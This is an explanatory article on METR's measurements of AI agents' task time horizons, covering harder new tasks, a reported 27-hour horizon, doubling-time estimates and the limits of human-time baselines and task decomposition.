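In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks to measure longer horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

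The 27-hour horizon is a rough estimate. If its interval were proportionally as wide as Opus 4.5's on Time Horizon 1.1, it would run from about 14 to 62 hours. The rise from 1 to 27 hours over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months. If the latest horizon were actually double or half the estimate, this simple calculation would give 3.5 or 5.3 months instead. Fitting a trend to many models reduces the influence of any one of them.

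The new doubling time of about 110 days doesn't by itself show that progress has accelerated. It falls within the interval of 107 to 161 days around the January estimate for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, METR had already estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days in January.

Harder tasks also make forecasts difficult to check. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing Opus 4.6's result, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR already used. The 27-hour result looks much closer to the first forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

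Human time is also becoming a less useful measure for the strongest agents. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If an agent does better than everyone tested, the time those people spent doesn't show how long they would have needed to match its result.

Work that requires judgment is hard to grade. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results don't fit easily on a curve built from passes and failures, but leaving them out would limit the measure to work that software can check.

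Evaluators also cannot assume that the curve keeps its shape for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a flat stretch like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes could also appear beyond 30 hours. If it did, a large increase in the horizon there might reflect only a small gain in ability.

Cotra questions whether very long tasks are really single tasks. An hour of debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into parts. METR already counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most month-long projects divided as neatly, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work together on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested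 measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that the team can't do in parallel.
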